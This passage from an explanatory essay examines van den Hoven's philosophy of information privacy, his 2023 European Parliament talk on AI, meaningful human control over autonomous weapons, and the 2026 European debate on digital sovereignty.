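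Wiegel, van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2005), in *Privacy, Deontic Epistemic Action Logic and Software Agents*, showed how to write such rules in logic. They combined operators for what is forbidden (F), what someone knows (K) and what someone brings about ("STIT", for "sees to it that"). Suppose y is the physician of patient x, and A(x) is a fact about x's health. For any other person z, the rule of medical confidentiality is:

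(Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x)) → F[y STIT: K_z A(x)]

In words, without the patient's consent, it is forbidden for the physician to see to it that anyone else knows the fact.

They tested the approach on life insurance, where the hospital's problem is more acute because one company handles both medical and commercial data. The table shows part of the permissions list for an applicant's medical data, from the version in Wiegel's thesis, *SophoLab* (2007).

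| Role | May supply the data | May use the data | Must protect the applicant's privacy | May decide on the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Administrative staff | No | No | No | Yes |
| Medical underwriter | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insurer's physician | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Applicant's own physician | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the program, each item of data carries a label for the sphere it came from. Anyone who requests the data has to state the intended use, which the program compares with the label. Each rule was fairly simple, but the researchers soon had trouble keeping track of how the rules worked together. In the table, the staff who decide on an application may not use the medical data. This rule protects the applicant, but it makes the staff epistemically dependent on a colleague, since they presumably have to trust the underwriter's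 assessment.

The list does not explain why the boundary should be where it is. Wiegel assumes that rights and obligations follow from "need and custom" without discussing their origin. Van den Hoven says that designers must argue for each permission case by case, and his other reasons for protecting data can supply some of the arguments. An argument from informational injustice would be circular, because a transfer is unjust when it crosses a boundary, so its injustice cannot also determine where the boundary should be.

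Nissenbaum has since described contexts as structured social settings, each with its own activities, roles and purposes. A passage from her book *Privacy in Context* (2009), quoted by Internet2, uses voting as an example. Established practices keep each ballot secret while allowing an accurate count that officials can account for, and new voting technology can upset this balance. The purposes of an election thus help show which flows of information are appropriate.

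Suppose a hospital has to decide whether a billing clerk may see diagnoses. The hospital needs an answer to complete van den Hoven's list, but the list doesn't supply one. Nissenbaum would ask whether letting the clerk see them serves the purposes of health care, which include patients being willing to tell their doctors the truth. That question is more helpful, although people will disagree about the purposes of a hospital that also has to make a profit. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) herself expected groups with different interests to fight over what "context" means. Her account is the better guide to what should go on the list, though his is more useful to the programmer who has to enforce it.

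### Knowing a person

The fourth reason is moral autonomy, by which van den Hoven here means people's freedom to shape their own moral lives. He gives two arguments for it.

The first comes from the philosopher David Velleman, who holds that being a person involves choosing how to present oneself to others. When teenagers' explicit pictures leak beyond their circle of friends, van den Hoven suggests, they are embarrassed less by the content than by losing control of their public image. Other people's judgements can also change how someone sees herself. If everyone around her has a fixed idea of who she is, she will find it harder to try out a different way of living.

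The second argument is about the limits of what outsiders can know. Bernard Williams wrote that people owe one another an effort at identification. They should see a miner as a man who has that title, perhaps proudly, perhaps because he had no alternative, and not just as a miner. Van den Hoven calls this "moral identification". A database can record the man's job, but not what it is like for him to do it. He may also see himself as still trying to become better, while a profile describes him only as he was when someone compiled it.

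Outsiders should therefore be modest about claiming to know a person, however much data they have. The encyclopedia entry, citing a 2015 article by Koen Bruynseels and van den Hoven, calls the opposite attitude "epistemic and moral immodesty". In 2023, van den Hoven gave a similar warning about using AI to claim knowledge of people.

The two arguments support different kinds of protection. If people need to control how they present themselves, others should have less access to their data. The argument from modesty mainly limits what others may conclude from the data they already have. Even someone who keeps an accurate file can go wrong by treating it as the whole person. Often the best remedy is to ask the person it describes. A benefits office that lets a parent explain a strange entry before accusing her of fraud shows her more respect than one that just deletes the entry.

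### Inferences

Van den Hoven wants to protect identity-relevant information because of what people can work out from it. Jakob Thrane Mainz, in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that inferring something about a person never violates anyone's right to privacy if the original information was legitimately obtained. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that Tom can infer that his kidneys have failed. Tom learned about the dialysis from Smith and what dialysis implies from a textbook. He was entitled to both pieces of information, so Mainz finds it hard to see how his inference could wrong Smith. Mainz compares this to Robert Nozick's view that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps.

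Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree. They imagine an actress who posts her DNA online to support research, without knowing that it reveals a rare disorder she wants to keep secret. A researcher discovers the disorder from her DNA and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her right to privacy, because she never intended to disclose it. Mainz replies that their view leads to strange duties. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck tend to vote Republican, and he cannot help drawing the conclusion. If a neighbour who owns one wants to keep his politics private, Tim would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever the neighbour talked about his truck.

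This is a good argument against forbidding people to think, but van den Hoven does not need to do that. He never says that every use he would restrict violates a right to privacy. He can let Tom draw his conclusion and still object if Tom passes it to Smith's insurer, because that would move medical information into the commercial sphere.

Van den Hoven and Mainz disagree more deeply about the accumulation of information. Van den Hoven describes harm that builds up when people release scraps of information on different occasions, until someone can assemble a full picture of the victim. Each release may be innocent, much as each car adds only a little to a city's smog. A rule against compiling such profiles could then be justified even if no single inference wrongs anyone. Mainz is also willing to concede that companies and governments obtained much of their data illegitimately, and his principle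 does not cover inferences from that data.

### Can liberals and communitarians agree?

Van den Hoven hoped his reasons would avoid a long-standing dispute between liberals and communitarians. Liberals stress the individual's right to privacy, while communitarians such as Amitai Etzioni worry that anonymity lets people escape their duties to the community. Both oppose harm, exploitation and discrimination, so he thought both could accept the first three reasons. Only the fourth depends on the liberal idea of a self that chooses what to be.

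A case from Maryland supports van den Hoven. A banker illegally accessed medical records, found out which of his bank's customers had cancer, and made them pay off their loans. De Bruin takes the case from a book by Etzioni and uses it to defend privacy on liberal grounds. The banker harmed these customers and used medical data in the commercial sphere, and we can condemn both without settling the nature of the self.

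But people can condemn the banker and still disagree about data protection. De Bruin describes liberal sceptics, such as the legal scholar Richard Posner, who see privacy mainly as a way of hiding discreditable facts. They admit that disclosure can hurt people but think free speech, security and economic growth matter more, and that individuals should deal with most of the problems themselves. A communitarian could accept the argument from harm and conclude that the police need more data to prevent harm.

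The third reason is also less neutral than it looks. Walzer's boundaries depend on the meaning a community gives its goods. If a community saw nothing wrong with employers reading medical records, an employee who objected would find little in his theory to appeal to, but a liberal would still want to protect her.

The fourth reason does not divide liberals from communitarians as neatly as van den Hoven says. De Bruin's sceptics are liberals, but appeals to autonomy do not persuade them, since someone peeping through an office window does not stop anyone inside from dancing. Communitarians, for their part, could accept the part of the fourth reason that concerns moral identification. They may reject the idea that people author their own lives, but they can still agree that a miner deserves an effort to see his work as he sees it. This matters if Seynhaeve is right that harm is a poor foundation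 for data privacy. He would base it on respect for persons instead, and moral identification is the part of van den Hoven's theory closest to that principle.

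## What does he say about AI and Europe's digital sovereignty?

Van den Hoven gave his fullest public statement on AI in a talk at the European Parliament on 15 November 2023. ChatGPT was a year old, and the EU's AI Act was still a draft. He began with social media. Technology companies had kept the profits, he argued, and left society to pay for the disinformation and the loss of trust. He expected AI to make this worse. He thought the AI Act already covered the familiar complaints about AI, such as bias and opacity, so van den Hoven spent most of the talk on four other concerns:

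- Trust: people may lose confidence in journalism, science and politics, and it may be extremely hard to restore.
- Democracy: public debate may wither if people cannot tell useful information from rubbish.
- Responsibility: AI may take away the knowledge and control that people need in order to be responsible for what they do.
- Knowing people: those who hold enough data may claim to know a person better than she knows herself.

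### Fog machines

Van den Hoven thinks the most dangerous technologies are those that stop people from seeing the world and the needs of others clearly. He compares them to "fog machines" because they make it easy to ignore our common humanity and our own responsibility. The image goes back to *Evil Online*, his 2018 book with Dean Cocking, which attributes much of online cruelty to a "moral fog".

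Cocking and van den Hoven argue that ordinary people do much of the harm online, so philosophers miss it when they explain evil by a wicked character or a monstrous motive, as they often have. Online, people lose many of the cues that guide them face to face. Someone who joins in mocking a stranger does not see her cry, and hundreds of others are mocking her too. A group can also develop its own norms, so members of a forum that encourages self-starvation may think they are supporting a friend.

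This explanation could excuse people who cannot see that they are doing wrong. In the talk, van den Hoven says that ignorance excuses people only if they did not bring it on themselves, which suggests how he would answer. He also calls these tools "technologies of bad faith", which implies that some users welcome their ignorance. For example, a man who never asks whether a shocking video is genuine, because he enjoys sharing it, has helped to cause his own ignorance.

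### Is truth a goal of generative AI?

In the talk, van den Hoven said that generative AI only mimics the use of language to describe and refer to things. If its output represents the world correctly, he said, this is "a happy coincidence, not even a goal function". A goal function is the quantity that training is designed to improve.

The remark was a fair description of the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The model is scored on whether its prediction matches the text, even if the text is false. But developers in 2023 also trained models on ratings from people, who could mark down false answers they noticed. Truth therefore already had some influence on training, although raters could easily miss a fluent mistake.

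Training on checkable answers weakens van den Hoven's remark, as it weakened the case for calling ChatGPT's output bullshit. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Here a correct answer is the goal function. AlphaProof, an early example from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so its correct proofs were not a happy coincidence.

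However, Van den Hoven was talking about language that represents the world, and a proof checker needs no information about it. No program can calculate whether a minister took a bribe. Developers can reward a model for agreeing with good sources, but the model's accuracy then depends on the journalists and scientists who produced those sources, and he is worried about their institutions.

His worry about trust does not depend on the remark. A propagandist can use an accurate model to write more convincing lies. Even a computer-checked proof requires some trust from the public, because most people cannot read Lean and have to rely on mathematicians to confirm that the formal statement matches the announcement. This reliance is reasonable while people have good grounds for trusting mathematicians, but a better proof checker will not help people who have stopped believing experts in general.

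### Democracy and expertise

The second concern is much older than chatbots. In a paper he first presented in 1998, van den Hoven, in *Knowledge and Democracy in Cyberspace*, examined the view that democracy is valuable because it finds the right answers. One argument for this view is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose that n people vote on a yes-or-no question, where n is odd, and that each has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is:

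P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is 0.6, a single voter is right 60% of the time, but a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. If p is 0.4, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Disinformation can push p below one half. It can also lead many voters to make the same mistake, so that their votes are no longer independent and adding more voters helps much less.

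Van den Hoven had a different objection. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that nobody in a democracy of this kind should have a privileged position as a knower. But people have to defer to experts on most subjects, and sometimes others filter information for them. A judge in the United States, for example, may keep relevant evidence from jurors if it is too likely to mislead them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this "epistemic paternalism". Van den Hoven expected the internet to increase both deference and filtering.

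He suggested that such inequalities might be justified, but only if the community is good at arriving at true beliefs and is also just, so that the inequalities benefit those who are worst off. He warned that if people cared only about finding the right answers and forgot the moral worth of individuals, the result might be "cyber-guardianship", with those who know best in charge.

These conditions help in judging his 2023 proposal that Europe defend itself against disinformation and also experiment with AI that supports public deliberation. Suppose a city uses a model to summarise 10,000 comments on a housing plan. The summary has to leave most of them out, so whoever sets up the model is filtering what councillors learn. The city would need to check that the summary is accurate and includes the complaints of the tenants who stand to lose most.

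The EGE, the ethics group that advises the Commission, took a similar position a few months before the talk. *Democracy in the digital age* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2023), an opinion that van den Hoven adopted with the other members, recommends designing technology for democratic values. One of its examples is PubHubs, a non-commercial Dutch network on which museums, patient organisations and municipalities can run their own online communities. The group's statement on populism, *Defending democracy in Europe* (Biller-Andorno, Patrão Neves and colleagues, 2024), again calls for non-commercial platforms for deliberation. Both texts express the group's collective view.

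### Meaningful human control

The third concern is what makes people responsible. Van den Hoven lists freedom from coercion, knowledge, intention, certain mental and moral capacities, and control. He says "responsible AI" should mean AI that helps people meet these conditions. The system itself is not responsible, just as a lazy chair is not lazy but suits people who feel lazy.

Autonomous weapons threaten control in particular. Van den Hoven imagines one that works like the recommendations in an online shop, choosing a target because it resembles earlier ones. Campaigners had been demanding "meaningful human control" over such weapons since about 2013, but nobody had settled what it meant. Filippo Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza,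 who held that people are responsible for what they do when it comes from their own capacity to respond to reasons. The definition has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may justifiably hold her responsible for its effects.

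An anti-personnel mine fails the tracking condition because it will explode under a child as readily as under an enemy, even though the soldiers who laid it have every reason to spare a child. It can still meet the tracing condition, because the officer who ordered them to lay it knew what mines do. A drone might meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. It could distinguish soldiers from civilians very well, although nobody who built or ordered it understood when it was likely to make a mistake.

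On this account, having a person approve every attack is not what makes a weapon controlled. An officer who has ten seconds to decide, and cannot see why the system picked a target, contributes little by pressing the button. She is much like van den Hoven's epistemically enslaved users. The shopping-style weapon fails the tracking condition even if she approves each of its suggestions, because resemblance to an earlier target is not in itself a reason to kill someone. A weapon could also be under meaningful human control without anyone approving each shot, which will worry people who think a machine should never make that decision.

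In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp question the need for an account of meaningful human control. Such control is supposed to prevent responsibility gaps like the one Matthias described, but they deny that these gaps exist. In their view, some harms are nobody's fault, and the blame for others belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They argue that what matters is whether the machine's risks are morally acceptable.

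They are right that not every harm needs a culprit, but the tracing condition is useful before any harm occurs. An army needs someone who understands a weapon well enough to notice that it has become too risky, and who knows that she will have to answer for keeping it in service. The tracking condition is harder to apply. A commander, a manufacturer and a government may have different reasons for using the same weapon, and engineers cannot test whether it responds to the relevant reasons until somebody decides which ones are relevant. Van den Hoven co-edited a research handbook on the subject in 2024, according to HCSS's *Responsible by Design* (2025).

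### Knowing people too well

The fourth concern extends his earlier argument for modesty about what data can reveal. Van den Hoven mentions the claim that a few "likes" on social media reveal more about someone than a friend or partner knows. He fears that people who treat an AI system as an authority will find it hard to disagree with its assessment of a person. His warning also covers data from the brain.

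The EGE has since taken up that subject in a September 2026 statement on combining AI with neurotechnology. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the statement moves the focus away from individual devices and the privacy of brain data, and the group favours what it calls an "infrastructure approach". This goes beyond van den Hoven's point in the talk, which was about the respect people owe one another.

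### Importing technology and importing values

In 2023 he concluded that Europe must restore "the primacy of democratic politics". He did not expect companies driven by quarterly revenues to look after tolerance or the moral development of children, and he thought "one or two corporate ethical committees" would not repair the damage. He also warned of rival powers that use AI to run society according to other values. He did not name them, but the EU has called China a "systemic rival" since 2019.

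Van den Hoven does not seem to have published an article on digital sovereignty. He comes closest in two interviews from 2022. In *The EU has let market thinking prevail for too long*, published in his university's newspaper, Delta, he complained that Europeans had welcomed anything innovative without asking whether it fitted their ethical principles. He proposed online platforms that citizens would shape democratically, by analogy with public schools and libraries. His examples included Wikipedia and Barcelona's system for taking part in municipal discussions.

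By October 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown how much Europe depended on Russian gas. In TU Delft's *Developing and maintaining values in a digital society* (2022), van den Hoven said that Europe could not "keep on blindly importing this technology" from Silicon Valley, China or Russia, because Europe would lose its values.

The word "blindly" is consistent with Europe either building its own technology or continuing to import it with proper checks. Van den Hoven has some sympathy for the second position, since he praised the "Brussels effect", by which EU data protection law set standards for the rest of the world. But he also asked in the interview whether the GDPR and the AI Act were enough, and said that Europe's infrastructure and software had to be good enough.

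The EGE's 2023 opinion gives a reason to think checking is not enough. It uses Walzer's theory of separate spheres to criticise companies that turn success in technology into power over health or education. One of its examples is the Covid-19 exposure notification system. Apple and Google met the strict privacy standards set by European experts, and in doing so gained more influence over public health. Biller-Andorno and colleagues fear that the public sector will become a "junior partner" to a handful of foreign firms. A rule about what a product does with data cannot prevent this, because the problem is dependence on the supplier.

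### The sovereignty debate in 2026

European institutions now discuss this dependence mostly as a question of digital sovereignty. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented a package containing two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, as well as a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using AI in the energy system (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The Commission also wants to bar cloud companies from some uses if they fail new sovereignty criteria (Jahangir, *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*, 2026).

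The sums are large, including €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres by 2036. But Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes the headline figures as mostly "mobilisation targets", or money the Commission hopes to attract. Le Maistre's *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty 'package'* (2026), published the day after the announcement, found no sign that any capital had been committed. Open-source software, which comes closest to the public platforms van den Hoven wants, gets €2 billion over seven years.

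More European technology would not necessarily protect the values Van den Hoven cares about. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, concludes in *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026) that it is not. Plans for European AI often promise to follow "European values" without explaining how designers should do so, and some of their supporters also want to relax the rules that protect those values. The childcare benefits scandal supports this concern, since the Dutch tax authority used the risk model without any foreign company forcing it to. Van den Hoven could accept all this, since European engineers need Design for Values as much as anyone.

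TNO also mentions a danger that his argument about values does not cover, which is that a supplier can withdraw its product. US sanctions, for example, cut off the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court from Microsoft services. This could happen to users of an email program that protects privacy perfectly, so Europe has a reason to want alternatives even to products whose design it fully approves of.

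The economist Cristina Caffarra wants to keep values out of the discussion of digital sovereignty. She speaks for the EuroStack initiative, which is supported by nearly 500 companies and wants European suppliers to meet a larger share of European demand. In *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe* (2026), she complains of "sovereignty overload", as everyone attaches a favourite cause to the term. She says the purpose is growth and keeping more of the economic value in Europe, "not 'democracy' and 'European values'". She thinks private companies will have to lead because the EU is too slow and its member states too divided. She dismisses tougher enforcement of digital regulation as a distraction, since years of cases against Google did not give Europe a cloud industry.

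This is a serious challenge to van den Hoven's faith in the Brussels effect. The GDPR can make an American company handle data differently, but it does not create a European company for customers to switch to. But Caffarra's case is more political than she suggests. She objects to dependence partly because it limits Europe's ability to choose its own technological path, and someone has to choose that path. If private investors alone do so, Europe could end up with a Paris-based social media company that uses the business model van den Hoven blames for polarisation.

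Some members of Europe's national ethics councils have gone further than van den Hoven in linking digital sovereignty to values. In November 2025, they called it "an ethical imperative" in the NEC Forum's *Statement on Ethical Responsibility towards a Value-Based European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). They argued that Europe must be able to develop and sustain its own digital solutions as well as regulate those of others. The statement is close to van den Hoven's 2022 position, but it lists no signatories, so it cannot be attributed to him.

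Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*. They report that three American companies hold around 65–70% of Europe's cloud market and warn against spending everything on copying what those companies already do. They suggest that a public funder could instead impose a "virtual export restriction", under which research teams would have to show how their systems would work if they lost access to a key foreign model or chip. This resembles van den Hoven's meta-task responsibility, because people would have to deal with their dependence before it stops them from doing their job. A health ministry could apply the same test to its existing contracts by asking how long its hospitals could treat patients if a foreign cloud provider cut them off.
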